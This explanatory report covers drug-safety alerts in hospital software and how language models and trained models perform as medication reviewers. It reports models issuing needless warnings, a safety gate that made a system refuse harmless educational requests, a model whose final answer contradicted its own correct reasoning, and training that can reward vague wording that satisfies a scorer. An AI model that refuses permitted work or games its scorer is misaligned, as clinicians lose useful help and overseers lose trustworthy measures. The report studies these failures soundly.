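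Each of these changes carries a risk. A dose that is too low can leave an infection untreated, and 20 per cent too much of a drug with a narrow safety margin can do harm. But with a 25 per cent allowance, the alert would still fire for an overdose like the boy's, and doctors would no longer see many of the minor warnings that they get used to dismissing unread. The allowance should not apply to drugs such as digoxin, where even a small excess can be harmful.

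Ranking alerts by seriousness keeps the warnings but changes how they look. According to The Hospitalist, the airline industry sorts its alerts into tiers so that pilots can see at once how serious each one is. A hospital could use pop-up windows that interrupt the doctor only for serious dangers and show minor ones in the margin of the screen. Chien and colleagues recommend something similar for administrative messages that a hospital can't delete. If warnings about a dose 39 times too high and a dose 10 per cent too high look the same, a tired doctor may not read the text that distinguishes them.

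Hospitals can easily show that such clean-ups reduce the number of warnings, but it is harder to show that doctors then pay more attention to those that remain. Chou and colleagues tested their rules on past records, which left that question open. The best evidence that fewer and better warnings help is the Dutch intensive care trial of tailored interaction alerts that Bell and colleagues reviewed. Intensive care units have few doctors and similar patients, so alerts may be easier to tailor there than in a general hospital.

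The work is also slow. Wachter describes going through the alerts one at a time to find those that everybody dismisses. In Taipei the 20 most frequent messages accounted for about 80 per cent of the alerts, so a small team could deal with most alerts in a few meetings. But the remaining alerts come from many more kinds of message, which probably include the rare warnings that matter most.

### Flagging orders that look unusual

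A model trained on past orders could take over some of this sorting without anyone having to write a limit for each drug. Outlier detection assumes that most past prescriptions were reasonable. The model learns which drugs and doses doctors usually give to patients with a given age, weight, diagnoses and test results. It then estimates how likely each new order is, and the software shows a warning only when the estimate is very low.

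Much of the early research on this idea tested the product of an Israeli company, MedAware, so the developer had a commercial interest in the results. Such a system appealed to hospitals because it could raise no alerts on routine orders and still catch errors for which nobody had written a rule. For instance, a doctor might mistakenly choose a drug with a similar name from the menu, at a dose that is normal for that drug. A dose limit would miss the error, but a model could flag it because patients with that diagnosis almost never receive the drug.

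A model like this would almost certainly have flagged 38½ co-trimoxazole tablets. The ordinary dose check also flagged them, but the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed its warnings. Outlier detection would have helped the boy only if it had replaced enough of the other 190,000 warnings for one of them to read this one.

The positive predictive value of such systems is easier to measure than their sensitivity, the share of errors they catch. Reviewers can check a few hundred flagged orders and count how many were real errors, which gives the positive predictive value. To find the errors that the system missed, they would have to review thousands of orders that it did not flag. A system's sensitivity can therefore be unknown even when a high share of its warnings are correct.

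The main weakness of a model trained on past records is that it treats a common error as normal. Suppose a hospital's records contain 1,000 patients on spironolactone whose potassium rose above 5.5 mmol/L, and doctors left the dose unchanged for 850 of them. A model trained on those records will treat the unchanged dose as the ordinary choice and give no warning. If it flags anyone, it is more likely to flag a doctor who followed the European guideline and halved the dose. A written rule based on that guideline would flag the unchanged dose regardless of how many doctors had chosen it.

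Correct treatment can also look unusual to a model trained on past records. Patients with rare diseases, like the boy in San Francisco, have few similar cases in those records. Changes in practice cause the same problem. When the new European heart failure guideline allowed a lower starting dose of spironolactone, a model trained on older prescriptions could have flagged that dose as an error until it was retrained, whereas a fixed dose check needs only a new limit.

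Outlier detection is therefore most useful for slips, such as a wrong menu choice or a misplaced decimal point, which are rare and differ from what doctors normally do. It is a poor way to find dangerous habits. It also uses mainly the coded parts of the record, so it can miss a free-text note that explains an odd dose. A language model reviewing the order might find that note.

### Learning from what doctors dismiss

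Another approach is to keep the existing rules and train a model to select which warnings to show. The training data are easy to get because the ordering software already records every warning and whether the doctor went ahead. The model uses the drug, the patient, the department and the doctor's past responses to estimate the probability that the doctor will override a warning. The software hides the warning if that probability is above a threshold.

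Wachter heard an early version of this idea from people at IBM who were working on Watson, the company's AI system. If doctors always dismissed a warning for a certain kind of patient in certain circumstances, the software would stop showing it.

He also described a filter that checks one measurement against another. When a child in intensive care brushes their teeth, the movement can make the monitor record a heart rate of 200 and set off an alarm. If the blood pressure has not changed, the reading is almost certainly false, and a system with access to both measurements would suppress the alarm. This filter uses evidence about the patient's heart, whereas the one based on clicks uses evidence about the staff, who also dismiss true warnings when they are fatigued.

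In San Francisco, a doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed a correct warning about a massive overdose, and the boy who was given the overdose later had a seizure. In the training data for an override model, both dismissals would count as examples of a warning that clinicians do not want to see, unless somebody linked the warning to the boy's outcome and labelled the overrides as wrong. Trained on enough records like these, the model would learn to hide the warnings that tired people ignore, including some that they should have read.

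Standard accuracy measures would not reveal the problem. Suppose one type of warning appeared 1,000 times and doctors overrode it 980 times, including 20 times when they failed to recognise a real danger. A model that always predicts "override" would be right 98 per cent of the time, because the 20 missed dangers count as correct predictions along with the 960 justified overrides. If the hospital then hid this warning, doctors would also stop seeing it in cases like the other 20, where they had changed the order.

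Hiding the warning also stops new data from coming in, because doctors can't respond to a warning they never see. If the danger later becomes more common, for example because a new drug has arrived on the market, the records won't show it.

The kidney disease alert studied by Samal and colleagues shows that the problem goes beyond fatigue. Doctors overrode or postponed it about three times in four, so a filter trained on their clicks would probably have removed it. Yet patients whose doctors saw the alert had better blood pressure than those whose doctors did not. The clicks were a poor guide to whether the alert was useful, even though most of the reasons doctors gave for overriding it were sensible. Their comments would have been better training data, because a model could learn from them that the alert should not propose an ACE inhibitor for someone with a history of high potassium, and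 that it should appear later in the visit.

Hospitals can reduce these risks without giving up learned filters. Pharmacists could review a sample of overrides alongside the patients' later test results, and the model could train on their judgements of whether each warning was right. This takes far more work than collecting clicks, so the training set would be smaller. The software could also show a random few per cent of the warnings that the model would hide, to keep collecting data on them.

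The model that filters alerts should not be able to hide certain warnings. Wrongly hiding a reminder about a flu shot does little harm, but no estimate of what doctors usually do should be able to hide a warning about a dose many times the maximum. If that limit is a hard stop, doctors can't dismiss the warning, so there are no dismissals for the filter to learn from.

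## Language models as medication reviewers

In a medication review, a pharmacist or doctor checks everything a patient takes against the patient's diagnoses and test results, then decides what to stop, start or change. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) does not have enough staff to meet its targets for these reviews, and researchers have begun testing whether a language model could do part of the work.

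### A test on real patient records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The database covered 2.1 million adults and held coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no doctors' notes. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It received each patient's record in date order and had to list the safety problems and propose a specific action. It could not consult a drug reference.

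The researchers chose 300 patients. One hundred matched one of ten fixed prescribing-safety rules. Another hundred matched none of the rules but were similar to the first group in age, sex and number of medicines. The last hundred came from the remaining patients who matched no rule, and the model had flagged 50 of this group. The researchers excluded 23 patients because of poor data, leaving 277. An experienced clinician reviewed each record alongside the model's output, marked each listed problem as right or wrong, added any the model had missed, and judged the proposed action.

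| | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician found a problem needing action** | 206 | |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 | 100% |
| Model listed the right problems | 121 | 58.7% |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 | 34.5% |
| **Clinician found no such problem** | 71 | |
| Model flagged nothing | 59 | 83.1% |

The model's sensitivity was therefore 100 per cent and its specificity 83.1 per cent. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9 per cent), including 59 it correctly identified as needing no change. Of the patients who needed a change, only about one in three got a fully correct review.

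The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate, because the clinician saw the model's answer before forming an opinion, which makes it easy to agree. Normand and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged a problem in 96.4 per cent of reruns for patients it had flagged at first, and in 37.1 per cent for patients it had passed at first. The clinician had agreed with every initial pass, so either the later flags were false alarms or the clinician overlooked some real problems after seeing a clean result.

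### Sound guidance for the wrong patient

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 were factual errors, such as mistaking Monomil XL, a brand of angina tablet, for an opioid. In the other 153, the model mostly applied reasonable medical knowledge without enough regard for the patient or for how British doctors prescribe.

One patient was an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and marked frailty. Nine months earlier she had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model treated all four drugs as missing and recommended restarting them. That might be right for a younger, fitter patient with the same diagnoses, but the clinician considered stopping the drugs part of sensible end-of-life planning for her.

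Another woman, aged 76, had heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that is often too fast. She took verapamil, which slows the heart but can make heart failure worse. The model recognised the danger and recommended stopping the drug at once. But verapamil was probably keeping her heart rate down, so the first step should have been to find out why she was taking it and discuss a safer replacement with a specialist. This was the only failure the reviewers rated as potentially severe. A fixed rule would have found the same danger, but if it only warned of the danger, the doctor would still have to decide what to do next.

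The model's instructions may have made this kind of mistake more likely. They required definite actions and did not allow answers such as "refer to a specialist" unless the model stated what needed to happen. Their example of a good answer, for a patient taking both verapamil and a beta-blocker, began with "Stop verapamil immediately". Normand and colleagues accept that the demand for decisive answers may have contributed to the model's overconfidence.

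Correct instructions did not always prevent errors. A 56-year-old woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model flagged the tablets as duplicates and recommended stopping the smaller one, although the instructions had explained that doctors often combine tablets in this way.

A written rule would have done better than the model for a 68-year-old man taking the full dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The model recommended a lower dose because his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was 135 micromoles per litre. That would have left him less protected against a stroke. At that creatinine level, the guideline lowers the dose only if the patient is also about 80 or older, or weighs about 60 kg or less. A programmer could write that condition in two lines, and it would give the right answer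 every time, provided someone had recorded the patient's weight.

Most of the failures would have done little or no harm even if a doctor had followed the advice unchecked. The reviewers expected no harm from 48.3 per cent, mild harm from 43.5 per cent and moderate harm from 7.5 per cent. Medication reviews mainly concern long-term drugs, so a sudden disaster is less likely than in an emergency department. But the model did worst with the patients who most need a review. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 for people on up to four medicines to 0.65 for people on 15 or more.

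### How the fixed rules compared

The clinician also judged the fixed rules, except for two that the researchers had programmed incorrectly. Of the 73 patients flagged by the other eight rules, the clinician thought 22 (30.1 per cent) did not need the action that the rule implied. Agreement varied widely by rule. The clinician agreed with the rule in all six cases of verapamil or a similar drug in heart failure, and in all nine cases of an anti-inflammatory painkiller in someone with a stomach ulcer. The clinician agreed in seven of the ten cases of warfarin with an antibiotic, and in only five of the ten cases where a patient took methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can damage the liver, without a recent liver test.

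The rules were still good at finding patients who needed attention, because 20 of the 22 had some other problem.

The model flagged every patient for whom the clinician agreed with the rule (the paper gives the count as both 51 and 52), but for nine of them its list of problems omitted the danger the rule had found. A doctor who relied on the model would have opened the right patient's record but might then have fixed a different problem. If the model were scored only on whether it flagged the patient, it would get a perfect score on these cases.

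### Patients who differ by one fact

Incomplete records could explain some of the NHS failures, since a model can't take account of a conversation that nobody coded. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* by writing short cases that contain every fact the model needs. Their test, MedPIC-Bench, measures whether a model can tell when a safety rule applies and when it does not.

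They started with published recommendations, including an American list of drugs that are risky for older people and official advice on medicines in pregnancy. One recommendation is to reduce the dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance measures kidney function, and higher is better. A pair of cases for this rule would describe the same patient twice, once with a clearance above 30 and once below it. The answer options stay the same, but the correct answer is tramadol in the first case and "None of the above" in the second. The model gets each case separately, with nothing to link it to the other.

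Experts checked every question and discarded the ambiguous ones. The final test has 284 ordinary questions about a fixed patient and 183 in which the researchers changed a fact that decides the answer. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6 per cent on the ordinary questions and 45.1 per cent on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones.

| Model | Rule applies | Rule does not apply | Both cases in a pair correct |
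|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.0% | 55.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Average of all 28 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Most models were much better at giving a warning when the rule applied than at withholding one when it did not. MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, had the highest score when the rule applied but a poor one when it did not. Its medical training made it a good deal better than the general model of the same size, but the imbalance remained.

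In one case, Lingshu-32B, another medical model, reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave a wrong one. The patient was a 73-year-old man with back pain and a creatinine clearance of 52, well above the limit for tramadol. The model's explanation included this value and identified "None of the above" as correct. It then added a general warning that tramadol builds up when the kidneys are weak, and gave tramadol as its final answer.

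When models wrongly kept a warning, their explanations included the changed fact 85.6 per cent of the time. Doctors may not catch these mistakes by reading the explanation, because it usually contains the right fact and looks careful.

The multiple-choice format makes some errors seem more important than they are in practice. A doctor might reasonably start a 73-year-old whose kidneys work moderately well on a low dose of tramadol, even though the rule does not require it. A needless warning is also less dangerous than a missed one, though it adds to alert fatigue, and an unnecessary dose reduction can leave a patient in pain. The test also can't show that rulesets are better overall. A program containing the published rule would score 100 per cent, but only because every question comes from an existing rule.

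In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that training can reduce this weakness. They gave models a prescription and a structured patient profile, and asked whether the prescription was safe. Before training, removing the profile hardly changed the models' accuracy. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 47.7 per cent of safe prescriptions. This fell to 16.0 per cent after training on examples that linked each risk to a fact about the patient, and to 9.7 per cent when the model also learned to write down the evidence for each risk before deciding. None of the drugs in the test had appeared in the training cases. However, another language model had written all the cases, so the improvement may be smaller on real records, which are messier.

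### Whether newer models are better

The models in these studies span about three years of development, and the best have improved a great deal. In *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 had to choose the safest of three drugs in simulated consultations. When the risk was a drug interaction, it was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One of the wrong options was always a drug that treats the patient's illness but is unsafe for that patient, which may explain the below-chance score. DeepSeek-R1 reached 38.1 per cent.

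Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when a rule did not apply than when it did, so needless warnings are not inevitable with language models. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.2, released after GPT-5, scored lower than it in every column of the table, and gpt-oss-120b, the model from the NHS study, got more pairs right than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Normand and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer slightly lowered its score, mainly because it raised more false alarms.

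The best model in MedPIC-Bench got fewer than half the pairs right. None of these comparisons includes the flagship models released since summer 2026, and a hospital that wants to use one would have to test it on its own patients.

### A pharmacist and a model together

Hospitals are more likely to give pharmacists a model than to replace them with one. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, compared both arrangements in Singapore. They wrote 40 complex cases covering 16 medical and surgical specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors based on real ones from a hospital's records. Each case included a free-text clinical note. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

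Pharmacists working alone identified 46 per cent of the errors, and pharmacists using the model identified 61 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone had found 51 per cent in an earlier round that compared five models. There were only six pharmacists, so the differences between the three arrangements could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The results for errors that could have caused serious harm are encouraging but just as uncertain. The model alone caught 52 per cent of them, and a pharmacist with the model caught 66 per cent, about one and a half times as many as a pharmacist alone.

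The model made pharmacists worse at one task, spotting dosing errors. They caught 52 per cent of these errors alone and 43 per cent with the model's help. Ong and colleagues suggest this is because the model's training data were not limited to reliable or up-to-date dosing guidelines. Pharmacists who see a confident review that doesn't mention the dose may also check the dose less carefully, as the nurse in San Francisco did after the barcode scan. Dose limits are among the easiest rules to write, so hospitals have little reason to leave them to a model.

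False alarms were common too. The expert panel had not identified about two in three of the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed on its own. Giving the model the hospital's own drug guides did not help, although it improved the other four models. Ong and colleagues did not include an ordinary rule-based system for comparison, because such systems vary too much between hospitals. The study therefore can't show whether a pharmacist would gain more from a language model or from better rules.

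### Advice that leaves something out

The failures so far have mostly been errors of commission, in which a model recommended or flagged the wrong thing. A model can also make errors of omission, in which it leaves out a test or treatment the patient needs.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both. They took 100 questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across all the cases. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated how helpful or harmful each action would be. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most extreme rating.

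The revised study, with tests run in May and June 2026, focused on 20 recent language models and four commercial tools that search medical literature before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, depending on the system. The commercial tools had the fewest severe errors. Across all the systems, more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions.

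Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. This advice could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any model's. Hard stops would not prevent that harm, because they only block actions.

Suppose a patient on spironolactone has been vomiting for two days, and a model recommends fluids and an anti-sickness drug. Both are reasonable, and a rule that checks each proposed action will allow them. The danger is that nobody has asked for a potassium test. A reminder rule could catch the omission, as warnings about missing tests did at the Denver clinic, but only if its author had thought of vomiting. In the NHS study, one of the fixed rules checked whether patients on methotrexate were missing folic acid, a vitamin that reduces the drug's side effects. The model overlooked this omission in several patients.

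The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the danger from omissions. The language model that did the scoring often marked an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a family doctor might well arrange without being told. The scores therefore show what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete, which most doctors presumably would not. The cases also came from outpatient clinics, where doctors usually have time to notice an omission.

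Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study with 101 doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to the model improved the plans, but doctors who used AI still scored below many of the models working alone. They exchanged only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case on average and left out many of its good suggestions. The scoring favours complete lists over short ones, which puts busy doctors at a disadvantage. The doctors also thought of things that GPT-5.4 had missed, and adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above the model's.

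Clinicians in real clinics also fail to act on good warnings. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial that randomised groups rather than individual patients, examined a language model that raised a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's record as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8 per cent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6 per cent.

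The trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the correct antibiotic, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. A higher share of useful warnings is evidently not enough to change what clinicians do.

### The case for learned judgement

The best argument for using a language model is that it can find problems in patients whom no rule has flagged. In the NHS study, the final group had 95 patients with usable data, none of whom matched any of the fixed rules. The model flagged 51 of them, and the clinician confirmed a problem that needed action in 46 of those 51. At any moment, the eight working rules together would flag about 0.14 per cent of patients, but Normand and colleagues estimate that 41.5 per cent of the patients who matched no rule needed some change to their treatment.

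That estimate is surprisingly high, and it depends on one clinician who had already seen the model's answers. The eight rules were also a small selection from a published set of 56. But even if the clinician was wrong about half of these patients, the rules would still have missed far more problems than they found, and a committee couldn't write a rule for each one.

A model can also combine risks that are minor on their own. Suppose a woman has taken spironolactone for a year. Her potassium was 4.9 three weeks ago, and her kidney function is reduced but above the limit for halving the dose. A nurse has noted that she has had diarrhoea since Sunday and takes ibuprofen for her knee. The earlier spironolactone rule would not stop her next prescription. A pharmacist who read the note would want a blood test that day, and a good model might recommend one too. Someone could add rules for diarrhoea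 and ibuprofen, but the software would first have to find both in the nurse's typed note.

This coverage creates a lot of work. The model would flag about 46 per cent of ordinary patients, so a practice with 10,000 adults would have around 4,600 to review. About 450 of them would have no problem. A pharmacist would need to correct the list of problems or the proposed action for many of the others, since the model got both fully right for only about a third of the patients who needed a change.

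The model can also fail to use a note it has access to. A 95-year-old man in the NHS study had two ACE inhibitors on his list, ramipril and quinapril. According to a comment in the record, he was taking ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock. The model warned about the duplicate anyway. Developers can add rules to a language model's instructions to prevent mistakes like this, but those rules can fail in the same way as the advice about combining tablets did.

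## Placing the rule: in training or outside the model

Developers can put a safety rule in a language model's instructions, build it into the model's training, or run it as an external check that tests each proposed action before anyone carries it out. Training makes dangerous proposals rarer but doesn't rule them out. An external check can stop every proposal its rule covers, but only if it receives the right facts.

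### Penalties in a sepsis model

Researchers tried building safety rules into training before language models were common in medicine. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays low, add vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality in septic shock, the severe form, at over 40 per cent, and notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.

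In 2018 a team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained it on old hospital records using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the software divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks, sorted each block into one of 750 patient states, and suggested doses for it. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission.

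Nobody had written down which of the AI Clinician's doses were dangerous. Critics pointed out that it sometimes recommended vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that doctors' practice varies widely, but accepted that the model could have learnt some wrong decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

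A model of this kind can also change doses too abruptly. If it uses only the patient's current state, a small change in blood pressure can move the patient into a neighbouring state with a very different recommended dose. Sudden vasopressor changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, according to *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated version of the problem for testing learning methods. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) modified a related sepsis model so that it recommended fewer large jumps.

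The group that developed the AI Clinician later added explicit safety rules to the model's training. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Two were failures to treat very low blood pressure. The others were giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure and giving fluids at the maximum rate to a patient who already had too much fluid. They subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision met one of these definitions, then retrained the model.

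The records contained 984,269 decision points. Doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of them, the original model at 20,079, and the retrained model at 18,929. The penalty reduced the number of hazardous choices by only about 6 per cent compared with the original model. The model can still choose a hazardous action if the expected reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

All four definitions use recorded measurements and doses, so an external check could have caught every one of the 18,929 choices. However, almost three-quarters of the doctors' hazardous choices were to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient whose average blood pressure was below 55, when the traditional target is above 65. A check could not correct these by capping a dose, so it would have to select a treatment or call a clinician. Some of these choices may also have been reasonable, since Festor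 and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate low blood pressure in patients who are otherwise fairly well.

### Scoring answers by their effect on the body

Abdullah and colleagues trained a language model using a more elaborate version of the same idea. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model with 7 billion adjustable weights, and 1,750 clinical questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Separate software then picked out the drugs, diseases and test results in each answer and looked them up in a knowledge graph, a database of 847,392 medical concepts and the links between them.

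A second neural network uses the graph to score each answer from 0 to 1:

```
score = limits × plausibility × (1 − interaction)
```

The *limits* value falls as an answer pushes a measurement such as potassium out of its normal range. *Plausibility* depends on whether short chains of links in the graph connect the concepts in the answer. *Interaction* is the severity of the worst drug interaction, from 0 for none to 1 for the most severe.

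Suppose a patient on spironolactone has a urinary infection and one answer proposes co-trimoxazole. If limits, plausibility and interaction severity are all 0.9 (invented values), the answer scores 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.08. Another answer proposes an antibiotic that does not raise potassium. With 0.95 for both limits and plausibility and no interaction, it scores 0.90. Averaging the three parts would give the co-trimoxazole answer 0.63, because the two high values would offset the low one. When Abdullah and colleagues tried averaging, the share of answers their scorer counted as safe fell by 4.6 percentage points.

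For each question, the software pairs a better-scoring answer with a worse one. It then trains the model with ORPO, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The updated model writes eight new answers to every question, and the process runs for five rounds. As the cruder mistakes disappear, the average score gap within a pair shrinks from 0.42 to 0.22, so later rounds train the model on subtler differences. After training, the model answers without the scorer or the graph.

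### Training compared with checks at run time

The researchers tested the result on 500 further scenarios. One comparison model was trained with ordinary ORPO on 5,000 pairs of answers ranked by people. For two others, the study's fixed checker screened each answer at run time for contraindications and breaches of preset limits. If an answer failed, the model generated another, up to three times. In one version, the software also returned a description of the error to the model.

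| Method | Safe according to the training scorer | Passed the rule checker | Impossible statements found by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tuning only | 58.4% | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| Training on human preferences | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Rule check with retries | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| Rule check with retries and an explanation | 79.4% | 83.7% | not measured |
| GPT-4 with five safety examples | 80.6% | 78.2% | not measured |
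| Training on physiological scores | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

Training on physiological scores gave the best result in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the scorer. The first column, the study's main measure, uses the same scorer that ranked the training answers, so some of the improvement may be specific to that scorer. With the separate rule checker, the lead over retries with an explanation shrinks from 11.4 points to 2.7. That column is biased in favour of the retry methods, because they used the same checker to select their answers.

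The physicians' judgements avoid both problems, but they covered only 100 answers per method. With samples that small, the difference between 5.1 and 9.8 per cent could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the 14.1 per cent for ordinary preference training is more convincing.

Even after retries, the two run-time methods produced answers that failed their own checker 17.6 and 16.3 per cent of the time. The software apparently let the last attempt through, whereas a hard stop would have withheld those answers and sent the questions to a clinician. The study therefore compares training with retries, not with a block. It also did not count refusals as safe, because each scenario required a recommendation. In a hospital, sending one question in six to a pharmacist might be tolerable for difficult cases but excessive for routine ones.

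Training a model could greatly reduce how often a hard stop placed behind it interrupts people. Without retries, 13.6 per cent of the trained model's answers failed the rule checker, compared with 45.4 per cent for the model that had only medical fine-tuning.

The trained model's answers were still unsafe 9.2 per cent of the time on the study's main measure. Most of the violations were minor, such as a slightly imprecise dose, but about 20 of the 500 scenarios ended in a moderate or severe violation. The largest source of error was missing information in the knowledge graph, mostly about drugs for cancer, where treatment changes quickly.

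Experts wrote all the scenarios, and none came from a patient's record. Real notes are longer and contain old text that doctors have copied forward. Adding abbreviations, shuffled sections and missing test results lowered the trained model's safety score from 90.8 to 84.2 per cent. This gives some idea of the effect of untidy notes but does not replace a test on real ones. The training worked about equally well on other models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Nobody knows how much it would improve a current flagship model, since the strongest comparison here was GPT-4, released in 2023.

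### A potassium limit without its context

Somebody has to turn physiology into numbers for both the scorer and the rule checker. Abdullah and colleagues use potassium to explain why this is hard. They write that a threshold of 5.0 mmol/L can mean one thing when a doctor is monitoring a patient and another when choosing a treatment, and that it can also mean different things in a dehydrated patient and in one with too much fluid. Dehydration can reduce the kidneys' ability to remove potassium, so the level may fall once the patient has had fluids. A patient with heart failure who already has too much fluid may have no such easy remedy.

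Many limits also depend on conditions not stated in the question, such as whether enough blood reaches the kidneys, whether the patient takes the tablets, and when they took the last dose. Software that lacks these facts has to refuse more often or assume an answer. Moving the limit from a run-time check into training leaves the facts missing and makes the assumption harder to find, because it is now spread across the model's weights.

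Training on a score can also reward wording that satisfies the scorer without making the advice safer. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a model might name a class of drugs instead of a particular drug, attach a condition to an unchanged recommendation, or tell the patient to ask a doctor. For example, "consider a potassium-sparing diuretic if appropriate" could lead to the same prescription as "start spironolactone", but the scorer might find no specific drug to look up.

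Updating a trained limit also takes more work than editing a written rule. When a drug or guideline changes, the developers have to revise the graph, retrain the scorer and repeat the five rounds of training, which takes tens of hours of processor time. They then have to retest the whole model, because retraining could change its answers to unrelated questions.

### The calculator that was always right

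An external rule can be applied before the model, after it, or both. A study of vancomycin shows why this choice matters. Doctors give this antibiotic by drip for serious infections. Too little fails to control the infection and too much can damage the kidneys, so pharmacists measure the drug in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

Apolitical, an online network for public servants, summarises a test of a combined system at Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah in Malaysia. A fixed calculator worked out how quickly the patient's body cleared the drug, and a language model interpreted the results and wrote the advice. Two pharmacists scored the system's output on 30 past cases against what the hospital's pharmacists had recommended at the time.

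The calculator was right every time. The model's median score was 83 per cent for clinical judgement but only 58 per cent for predicting future drug levels. In 17 per cent of cases, or about five patients, it recommended a dose above a safety threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The calculator could guarantee only its own figures. It came before the model, so nothing fixed stood between the model's advice and the reader. A rule after the model would have caught all five doses:

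```
WHEN the model recommends a vancomycin dose:
    IF the daily total is above the safety threshold:
        HOLD the recommendation and CALL a pharmacist
```

Sending these cases to a pharmacist is safer than lowering the dose automatically, because some patients need an unusually high dose. With only five cases, the true rate could be much lower or higher than 17 per cent.

The model also failed in all 30 cases to say properly when to take the next blood sample. A dose limit would not catch this, because the dose might be acceptable. But a check can block the advice until it includes a time for the next sample. A further rule is needed to check whether that time is sensible.

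### Which tasks a check should cover

The vancomycin system had no check on its output, but a check that runs on too many kinds of output causes a different problem. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system with seven language-model steps and a "drug-state safety gate", which compares drugs with the patient's condition using a short list of dangerous combinations. The list includes succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that releases potassium from muscle cells, in a patient who already has high blood potassium (hyperkalaemia), and loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, in a patient with a fever.

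The gate can make the system refuse a task or add a warning. Suppose someone asks the system to translate a patient leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a temperature of 38.5°C. A faithful translation would repeat dangerous advice, so the system might add a warning in the leaflet's language.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco measured the effect with HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test built from clinicians' conversations, in which another language model grades the answers. When they ran the gate on every type of task, the overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points. The system began to refuse harmless requests, including educational questions and requests for help answering misinformation, because they mentioned a drug. Cruz and Rey-Blanco then limited the gate to documents that direct treatment, such as prescriptions and discharge handouts. They credit the limited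 gate with raising the score by 2.2 points.

Neither number is precise. The fall of 13.8 points comes from a trial run on 50 cases, with an estimated random error of about 7 points. In another experiment by the same team, a change that seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 cases lost 2.5 on the full set of 525. The gain of 2.2 points comes from the full set, but it is about as large as the random error there. The evidence that the wider gate causes refusals is more reliable than the exact size of the loss, because the same pattern appears when models apply a safety rule to a patient it does not cover.

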